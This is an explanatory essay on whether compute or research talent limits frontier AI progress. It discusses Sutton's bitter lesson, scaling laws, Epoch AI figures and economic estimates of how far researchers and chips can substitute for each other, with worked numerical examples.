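# Compute versus talent: which input limits frontier AI progress

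## What it means for compute or talent to be the limiting input

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advance it using two expensive inputs, compute and talent. Compute is the work that AI chips do, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), but the word can also mean the stock of chips. Talent is the number and skill of the researchers and engineers who develop the models. AI developers disagree about which of the two decides who leads. The answer matters to companies choosing between another data centre and another research team, and to governments that restrict chip exports, betting that chips are what their rivals lack.

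The limiting (or "binding") input is the one that would raise progress most if a developer had a little more of it, given how much the developer has of the others. An input can be important without being limiting. To compare chips with people fairly, "a little more" has to mean the same extra spending on each. A laboratory is limited by compute if its good researchers wait in a queue for chips, and by talent if it fills its chips with badly chosen experiments. The limiting input can also change over time. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), said that some researchers in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but lacked the computers to show convincingly that those ideas worked.

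### How a frontier model is made

A researcher starts with an idea, such as a change to the network's design, a different mix of training text or a new way to reward good answers. They test it by training one small model with the change and one without it, then comparing the two. If the change looks promising, researchers repeat the test on larger models, since a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Experiment compute is the compute used for this testing, for making synthetic (machine-generated) data and for training models that a company never releases. People decide what to try and how to interpret the results, while the supply of chips limits how many trials they can run and how large those trials can be.

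This exploratory work takes most of the research money. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final runs behind its released models cost 9.6% of that. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that the OpenAI figure is based on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year. The figure also measures spending, and because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, the final runs' share of the actual computing work is probably higher.

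Other staff meanwhile prepare the data by collecting text, images and code, removing duplicates and harmful material, and balancing the sources. This can take a great deal of labour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts.

The final training run then produces the model that the company releases. It starts with pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. Chips are the main input at this stage, and pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them for weeks or months. The researchers have already made most of their choices, and the engineers have to keep all the chips running.

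In post-training, staff train the resulting base model further on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this stage as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive. That rating may already be out of date. Sutskever told Patel that developers now spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on pre-training, though his only source was talk on Twitter.

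Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model, either for customers or inside the laboratory. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on it in 2024, according to the reports Epoch AI used. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more of it than older models did. When a laboratory runs its own models to write code or produce training data, compute does work that staff would otherwise do, so compute and talent become harder to separate.

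A developer can run short of one kind of compute and have enough of another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats training, experiment and inference compute as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside labour and data. The size of the final training run is a poor guide to a developer's total compute use. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5.

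Much of what researchers contribute is measured as algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method gets a model to the same test score with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a firm can double it by doubling its chips or by finding such a method. To find or copy the method, a firm needs know-how, which is knowledge of methods, data preparation and engineering. Employees carry much of this knowledge in their heads and take it with them when they change employers. Algorithmic efficiency doesn't measure talent alone, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

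### Four questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about compute and talent are often answering different questions. Some want to know what drives the whole field forward, and so why the best models of 2026 can do so much more than those of 2022. They need a score that is comparable across years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single number per model. An analyst can then estimate how much of the rise in scores is associated with growth in compute.

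Why one firm is ahead of another at a given date is a separate question. Published methods and better chips help every firm that can get them, so they cannot explain the gap between two firms that benefit from them equally.

Whether a firm should next buy compute or talent depends on the price of each as well as its effect on progress. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in an interview with The Information that high pay for the best researchers "is actually still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres. If he is right, a modest gain from better staff can justify enormous salaries, even at a company where compute takes most of the budget and has produced most of the past progress. However, Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that by the spring of 2026 some competing frontier laboratories feared they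 had spent too little on compute.

A latecomer can build on the exploring that the leaders have already done. It can read their papers, hire their staff or take apart an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation needs a stronger model to exist already, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it cannot directly advance the frontier. A cheap model that nearly matches the leader is therefore good evidence of what it costs to catch up, but getting there first may cost many times more.

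### A worked example

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, have models that both score 20% on a test. Over three years, each company multiplies its training compute by 1,000, while A's researchers double algorithmic efficiency and B's raise it sixfold.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of the score (the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). If efficiency counts in the same way as compute, the gain in log-odds is 0.79 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows.

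| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in physical compute | 1,000× | 1,000× |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 2× | 6× |
| Growth in effective compute | 2,000× | 6,000× |
| Gain in log-odds | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| Score, start and end | 20% → 77% | 20% → 83% |
| Part of the gain due to physical compute | 91% | 79% |

Compute explains most of the progress at these two companies, but none of the six-point gap between A and B, because both had the same amount. In a statistical study, the gap would appear as a developer effect, which is the part of model performance associated with the company after controlling for compute and date.

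B's threefold advantage in efficiency is small compared with the differences between real models. Mertens and colleagues found that among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into score 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Skill may explain some of that spread, but specialised models and fine-tuning choices also contribute to it.

The example also shows how much compute can substitute for efficiency. With no new ideas, A could match B by using three times as much compute, and it would lead with ten times as much. Large differences in compute therefore outweigh moderate differences in efficiency, but when firms have similar compute budgets, the more efficient one leads.

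### The main positions

Epoch AI argues in its essay that compute and capital are decisive. It names compute as the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and says better efficiency probably cannot make up for having ten times less. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has held a stronger version of this view since 2017. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that clever new techniques matter very little compared with seven things, the first of which is raw compute. He likens this to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computation win in the long run. But Amodei's list also includes the quality of the data and the numerical stability of training, which skilled people have to get right, so it leaves more room for talent than his remark about new techniques suggests.

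One view is that progress depends on a few researchers. Zuckerberg thinks a dozen or a couple of dozen elite researchers are enough for a major advance, according to *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs* (Çıtak, 2026). Sutskever's version is more careful. He told Patel that the industry now has "more companies than ideas", and he distinguished the compute needed to prove an idea from the compute needed to build the best system. He thinks existing budgets, including his own company's, are large enough to prove an idea, but he grants that much more compute helps in building the best system, especially while everyone works within the same paradigm. Someone who thinks compute is the limiting input could accept most of this and still dispute how often a new idea changes the paradigm, and whether a small budget is enough to tell the good idea from fifty bad ones.

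Others hold that the two inputs are complements, so that more of one helps little without more of the other. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. Inputs are complements when it is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) give arguments for both views. Someone eventually has to test every idea, and tests near the frontier take many chips, which suggests that the inputs are complements. But careful researchers can manage with fewer and smaller experiments, which suggests that talent can substitute for compute. Of their two models of four AI laboratories, the one that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments supports the complements view, and the other contradicts it.

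Finally, some observers think that progress depends most on how a lab is organised. In *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert applies an old saying about software companies, "you ship your org chart", to model training. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts five companies that could afford to develop frontier models and judges that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, got too little for their money. It attributes OpenAI and Anthropic's lead to their founding teams, culture, a well-positioned product and luck. This is one writer's judgement from spring 2026 and relies partly on an informal survey of which coding tools people prefer, but anyone who thinks compute alone limits progress has to explain these cases.

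### Why the evidence rarely separates the two

Researchers have used different methods to study these questions. Historical arguments and statistical studies mostly address the progress of the field, though the statistical studies also measure gaps between firms. Economic models estimate how far chips and people can replace each other. Experiments test whether new methods need large amounts of compute to work. Company accounts show what firms buy, and surveys show what their researchers think they lack. Case studies examine particular leads and failures, and measures of how quickly know-how spreads apply to latecomers.

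Outside controlled experiments, nearly all of this evidence is confounded because firms with more compute also attract better researchers. AI News quotes Zuckerberg as saying that having the most compute per researcher is an advantage "not just for doing the work, but for attracting the best people". Firms with more money can also spend more on both chips and staff. Epoch AI estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and concludes that the firms with the most compute probably also have the best talent.

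Talent can also attract the money to buy compute. Investors gave SSI $3 billion while it was concentrating on research and had no settled plan for making money, presumably because of who worked there. A firm that falls behind may try to buy talent and compute at once. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, after its Llama 4 model failed, offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and sped up its data-centre construction in the same year. It will therefore be hard to tell how much each input contributed to Meta's later models.

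In the worked example, suppose that with every tenfold increase in compute a firm also hires better researchers, who raise algorithmic efficiency by half. An analyst who sees only the compute would credit it with the full 0.79 in log-odds, although compute contributed 0.67 and the new researchers contributed 0.12. Comparing each company only with itself removes lasting differences in talent between companies, but it doesn't correct this error, because the chips and the new researchers arrive in the same years.

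Developer effects have a different flaw. A large one doesn't necessarily mean that the developer has brilliant researchers, because Mertens and colleagues include better datasets, stronger teacher models and good engineering in the effect. The most useful evidence comes from cases in which one input changed while the other stayed roughly the same, as when export controls cut a team's supply of chips but left its researchers in place.

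## What the bitter lesson says about people and computing power

People who think compute decides who leads often appeal to history, and especially to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation prove most effective in the end, by a large margin. He attributed this to the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He argued that most researchers nonetheless work as if the amount available to them will stay the same, in which case adding human knowledge to a program would be one of the few ways to improve it. But in little more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake the rest.

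### Sutton's four cases

The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on search, looking ahead through huge numbers of possible moves. This dismayed the many researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games they played against themselves.

In the 1970s, DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers used to program systems to look for edges and other hand-chosen features. Neural networks now learn their own features, and their designers build in little more than convolution,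 which applies the same filter at every position in an image.

Sutton sees one pattern in all four cases. Researchers build in what they know, which helps in the short term and is personally satisfying. Then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning. He grants that knowledge and computation don't have to conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one isn't spent on the other, and because built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He advises researchers to work on search and learning, and to build in ways of discovering things instead of what people have already discovered.

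### From methods to companies

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, separates two readings of Sutton's essay. On the "soft" reading, approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. On the "hard" reading, scale is all you need. Sutton's text supports the soft reading. The claim that the firm with the most compute leads goes further than either reading and doesn't follow from the essay.

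Sutton compares kinds of method, but the leading AI companies all use the same kind, training large neural networks, so his lesson can't be used to rank them. The falling cost of computation can't be used to rank them either, because a company with a tenth of its rival's budget can still buy only a tenth as much compute, however cheap chips become.

People also had to find the methods that scale. In September 2025 Sutton told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, was in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, an earlier backgammon program. But he said AlphaGo's makers had also found a new way to do the search. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a later interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he said that AI needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. His essay advises talented people on what to work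 on, and it gives no reason to think a laboratory can do without them.

Someone who favours compute could reply that good methods soon become public, and that whoever can run them at the largest scale then wins. That may well be right, but it depends on how quickly methods spread and how much a given advantage in compute helps, and Sutton gives no figures for either.

### What the numbers show

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso ran the best quantitative test of the historical claim. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields, then fitted a straight line between performance and the base-10 logarithm of computing power. The share of variation explained (R²) measures how closely the data follow that line. They scored chess and Go programs in Elo points, which rate playing strength from results against rated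 opponents.

| Field | Data points | Gain with ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | 18–22 | error smaller by 0.30–0.36°F | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| BP's exploratory oil drilling | 33 | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

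The protein-folding and oil results are weak. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate computing power. The oil study was meant to cover four companies, but the data for three were too sparse or implausible to use. The 85% for BP is also a share of what remained after the researchers removed the time trend, which they did because the easy wells run out first.

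Even the chess result doesn't show that chips deserve 88% of the credit and people 12%, because methods improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it. They also leave labour out of their calculation, arguing that it changed little compared with computing power. Their example is the American weather agency NOAA, whose staff fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. But a headcount doesn't measure skill, and the study has no measure of talent to compare with compute.

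There is a stronger case that computing power caused much of the improvement. NOAA tests whether a bigger computer would help by letting a forecast take longer to run than it could in normal use. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, close to the 242 that Thompson and colleagues found across many programs.

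These gains are steady, but each further step takes ten times as much computing power as the last. By the standard Elo formula, a chess program with the 242-point advantage from one such step should score about 80% in a match. Doubling the computing power adds about 73 Elo points, enough to score about 60%. A better program can therefore make up for a twofold disadvantage in computing power much more easily than for a tenfold one.

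The history of game-playing programs also supports both sides on whether compute or talent determines who reaches a milestone first. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of the hardware used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. In Go, costs peaked in 2008, when MoGo's creators turned to supercomputers, and again when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Record performances were expensive even though computation was getting cheaper. Yet the same paper cites a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994, several years before Deep Blue did. Nobody knew how to write such a program at the time, so IBM used an enormous machine.

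### Scaling laws

For language models, the argument from history takes a more exact form. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of smaller training runs and use to predict larger ones. A simple version is

L = L₀ + a × C⁻ᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and C is training compute. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large C became. The constants a and b come from the fit and depend on the recipe, meaning the network's design, the data and the training procedure. The curve applies when the developer increases the model's size and the amount of data along with the compute.

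If b = 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the reducible loss (the part above L₀), and halving that part takes about a million times the compute. If two companies use the same recipe, the one with more compute gets the lower loss. This connects Sutton's lesson to the claim about firms, but only while the recipes are the same. If the smaller company finds a recipe that lowers a by 10%, its loss falls as much as it would with about eight times the compute. Because the curve is so flat, even a small gain from scaling alone takes much more compute, so a modest improvement in method is very valuable.

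Scaling laws also changed how companies spend. Ilya Sutskever told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that companies love them because they offer a low-risk way to invest. He said that more data and compute will reliably give a better model, whereas hiring researchers and asking them to come up with something may give nothing. A company might therefore favour compute because its returns are easier to predict, even if research returns more on average. Lower loss is only a proxy for what customers and rivals care about, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities improve as the loss falls.

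### Brooks's reply

Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He thinks people still put their intelligence into AI systems, only in different places. Engineers design convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Having a network learn this instead, Brooks argues, would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and training regime, and they prepare the data. He gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign, because it hadn't learned that stop signs are red. If people fix this by labelling more images, they are still supplying the knowledge.

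Sutton and Brooks disagree partly about what counts as human knowledge. Sutton's essay accepts convolution, which builds in an assumption that suits nearly all images and is very different from a rule about stop signs. His later remark about fancy algorithms brings their positions closer. But they still disagree about data, and the evidence since 2019 favours Brooks on that point. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the recent gains on benchmarks to billions of dollars spent on doctors, PhDs and other experts who write questions and model answers. He compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to write specialists' knowledge directly into code. If he is right, some of the progress that seems to come from compute actually comes from expert labour. Much of that labour is done by people outside the small group of researchers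 whom AI companies compete to hire.

Brooks also complained that only very large companies could afford the computation, and he thought this couldn't last. He was too pessimistic about that, since the technology has kept advancing, but his observation about cost supports the case for compute and capital. If a spring 2026 count of five companies able to afford frontier development is roughly right, money determines which companies can compete, whatever determines how they rank. He added that Moore's law, the long-running growth in what a single chip can do, was slowing down. If computation stops getting cheaper, companies have to spend more to get more of it, and their budgets matter more than they did in Sutton's examples.

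### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton disagrees with the many people who treat large language models as the best proof of the bitter lesson. He told Patel that the models clearly use massive computation, but also build in a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for that kind of learning. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that researchers who start with human knowledge have always become locked into it. He admitted that he was speculating about why.

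If Sutton is right, people are a bottleneck even in today's most compute-heavy systems. He told Patel that nothing in current training methods makes a model good at applying what it has learned to new situations, and that models that do this well do so because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. His former student Khurram Javed made a similar point about synthetic data in the Sequoia Capital interview, asking who would produce it if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation. When the interviewer suggested that a developer could measure which dataset improves the model most, Javed replied that a person still has to decide what data to generate. Both men have a stake in this argument because they founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that learn from experience.

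In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton said he had no large-scale examples of his proposed design, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He explained that researchers still lack a reliable way for a network to keep learning without losing what it already knows. Language models remain at the frontier in 2026, and he said we will have to wait to see whether anything will supersede them. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70.

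### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever doesn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and the supply of text for pre-training is finite. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he told Patel that the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". He argues that proving an idea takes only moderate compute. His examples are AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, which ran on two graphics chips, and the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in which no experiment used more than 64.

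Patel answered that the transformer became the standard only after others had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with 50 ideas could tell which was the next transformer without a frontier laboratory's compute, and noted that OpenAI was thought to spend more on experiments in a year than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. This shows that the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in funding, but not that SSI has enough. Sutskever also runs a company with less compute than its rivals, which gives him a reason to think that ideas matter more.

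Sutskever later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, so reports that he had declared scaling finished went too far. The continued progress of frontier models in 2026 is therefore compatible with his view, though it counts against anyone who took him to mean that progress was about to stall. We can't tell from that progress whether compute or ideas caused it, because developers changed their methods while they added chips. GPT-5's smaller training run fits his claim that simply enlarging pre-training is no longer the best use of a large computer, but it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI needed for the experiments that found a better use.

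## Can researchers and compute replace each other? Models and estimates

To work out how far one input can stand in for another, economists use a production function, a formula for how much a firm produces from each combination of inputs. For AI research, Whitfill and Wu use

F = (γ × K^p + (1 − γ) × L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is labour. The weight γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The formula assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution, stays the same whatever a company's mix of compute and labour. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. When σ is 0, the inputs are perfect complements, so extra staff add nothing without extra chips.

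Whitfill and Wu assume that the speed at which algorithms improve depends on F^λ, where F is research effort and λ is at most 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Tripling research effort therefore triples the speed of progress at best. Whitfill and Wu also allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

### A worked example

Take a company for which compute and labour have equal weights (γ = 0.5), and count its present amount of each as 1. If it hires more people of the same quality and keeps the same chips, its research effort grows by these factors:

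| Elasticity (σ) | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6 | about 30 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

For a company thinking of doubling its staff, the elasticity hardly matters unless it is close to zero. It matters a great deal for very large changes, because hiring alone can increase progress without limit if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

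Because the weights are equal, the same figures apply to a company that adds chips and keeps its staff, but they can't be inverted to estimate the effect of losing chips. A company that loses 90% of its chips keeps 18% of its research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, 32% at 1 and 46% at 2.58. When the inputs are complements, dividing one by a large number lowers research effort by a larger factor than multiplying it by the same number raises it.

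A company can't determine which input is limiting from the elasticity alone, because that also depends on the weights, the prices and how much of each input it already has. It can use the elasticity to decide how to react when prices change. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to pay. At an elasticity of 2.58, the cheapest way to get a given amount of research is to use six times as much compute per researcher, which triples the ratio of compute spending to pay. At 1, the company should use twice as much compute per researcher and keep the same budget split. At 0.5, it should use only 1.4 times as much, and the ratio of compute spending to pay should fall by about 30%.

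### Two estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper, assuming that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts came from the data provider PitchBook, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips that each company was probably using. Pay data came from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise from job advertisements, news reports and salary websites. After allowing for lasting differences between the companies, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of the price of labour relative to compute. The slope of that line is their estimate of the elasticity.

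It came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's other model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They made this change because tests that resemble final training runs need more compute as those runs grow, so a fixed stock of chips supports fewer useful tests. They calculate the number of experiments as the company's experiment compute divided by its training compute, times a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is less than one standard error from zero. An elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

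A hypothetical company shows how the same facts can lead to both answers. Its headcount and pay stay the same while the price of compute halves, and it uses four times as much compute both for each training run and for its experiments overall. In the compute model, compute costs half as much and the company uses four times as much of it per employee, so the elasticity is 2. In the frontier-experiments model, each experiment needs four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much. The company still runs as many experiments per employee as before despite the higher price, so the elasticity is 0.

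The company's compute bill has doubled in both accounts, so a growing compute budget is not evidence for either. The company bought more compute because chips became cheaper in one account, and paid more because it still needed experiments that had become more expensive in the other. The choice of model does matter for hiring. A company that believes the compute model can expect new researchers to be productive even if it has no more chips for them. One that believes the frontier-experiments model should hire only as fast as it can add experiments, and should expect to buy more chips every year just to keep its existing researchers equally busy.

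### The one-third assumption

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. They based this ratio on a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

The slope depends on whether the ratio of experiment compute to training compute changed over time, not on its exact value. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same year implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on exploratory work as on its final runs, but using nine instead of a third throughout would leave the slope unchanged. Suppose instead that the imaginary company had only doubled its experiment compute while its training runs grew fourfold. It would then run half as many frontier experiments at twice the price, and the elasticity in the frontier-experiments model would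 be 1 instead of 0.

The assumption also affects the regression. In the frontier-experiments model, Whitfill and Wu explain experiment compute per employee using relative prices and training compute. But they calculate experiment compute as training compute divided by three, so training compute is on both sides of the equation. Once it cancels, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 means that at a given level of training compute, companies didn't employ fewer people when pay was high relative to the price of compute. The assumption excludes any response to prices in the number of experiments, which is half of what the model is about, although the elasticity could still have differed from zero if headcounts had responded. The assumption also accounts for much of why the model explains 98% of the variation.

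Whitfill and Wu admit in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot. They offer one argument against the compute model. If the model is right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the elasticity, but it changes it completely. The one-third assumption weakens this argument too, because adding a variable that is nearly the same as the one being explained would change the result even if the compute model were correct.

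The compute model probably overestimates the elasticity because it attributes all the growth in compute to falling prices. Companies also bought more because scaling laws predicted a return and investors were willing to pay. The estimate is also less stable than its small standard error suggests. With only the years from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89, which implies that compute and researchers are complements, though it is too close to 1 to be sure. Such price adjustments matter because better algorithms get more out of each chip, so useful compute may have become cheaper faster than rental prices suggest. If it has, the same growth in compute per employee implies a lower elasticity.

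Neither model measures talent in the sense that matters to a company competing for star researchers, because the headcounts include sales and operations staff and count every employee equally.

### Borrowing an estimate from factories

Without a good estimate for AI, Epoch AI borrowed one from American manufacturing, citing an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital as an example of how inputs are complements in many parts of the economy. It applied this to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research and progress keeps accelerating without new chips. Such an explosion would enormously increase labour while compute stayed fixed, so it depends on the same elasticity. Tom Davidson quotes and answers the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that if AI research were similar to manufacturing,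 and compute and labour had equal weights, progress could never go faster than about six times its present speed, however many researchers were added.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find fewer and fewer of these algorithms. But money and people have poured into both fields over the same period, which could also explain why they advanced together.

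Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. In studies of manufacturing, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, mostly over short periods. Studies of longer periods find higher elasticities. He cites the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that firms which suddenly have more workers than machines can't use the extra workers well at first, but later invent production methods that can. Similarly, new researchers at an AI company that hires quickly might have to wait for chips until the company reorganises its work around smaller experiments.

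The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson reports that Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two forecasters of AI progress, asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. According to the table above, a company would need 36 times as many ordinary researchers for the same speedup if the elasticity is 1, and no number would be enough if it is 0.5. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and no company could hire only people as good as its best employee. But if the answer is even roughly right, a company short of chips should hire better researchers before hiring more.

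Davidson's next objection is that research needs experiments, and needs compute only to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these need more compute as models grow. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen a lot over ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is also a reason to doubt the one-third assumption, under which each company's number of frontier experiments stays constant. The weak point is his claim that progress has been steady. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the evidence for a constant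 rate of software progress is quite weak.

Davidson gives the most weight to two other points. First, he argues that there are several routes to better AI, including cleverer experiments and better software around existing models, and that compute is a hard limit only if it blocks all of them. Second, the ceilings implied by the economic estimates seem too low to him. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers couldn't speed up progress even tenfold. His best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He bases this on his intuition and on conversations with AI researchers about the very question in dispute, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

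The disagreement matters much less to a company than to someone forecasting an intelligence explosion. Few companies could expand their staff tenfold quickly. If one did so with the same chips, its research effort would grow by a factor of 2.4 with the elasticity estimated for manufacturing, and by a factor of 2.8 to 3.2 with Davidson's range.

### A laboratory of slow researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier developer and has 4,000 researchers and engineers working for a year. SlowCorp has 800 working for a week, none better than the median at today's frontier companies. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 working for 50 years, all of them world-class.

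Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. If worse and slower staff would slow a company that much, he argues, better and faster staff should speed it up by a similar factor. He expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and most likely about 20 times as fast. Anyone who thinks compute is the real limit should expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp, since both have the same amount of compute.

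But someone who thinks the inputs are complements can accept the guess about SlowCorp and still reject the one about AutomatedCorp. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort by a factor of 5.5, while multiplying labour by ten increases research effort by only 80%. The two changes alter research effort by the same factor only at an elasticity of 1, so the argument from symmetry nearly assumes its conclusion.

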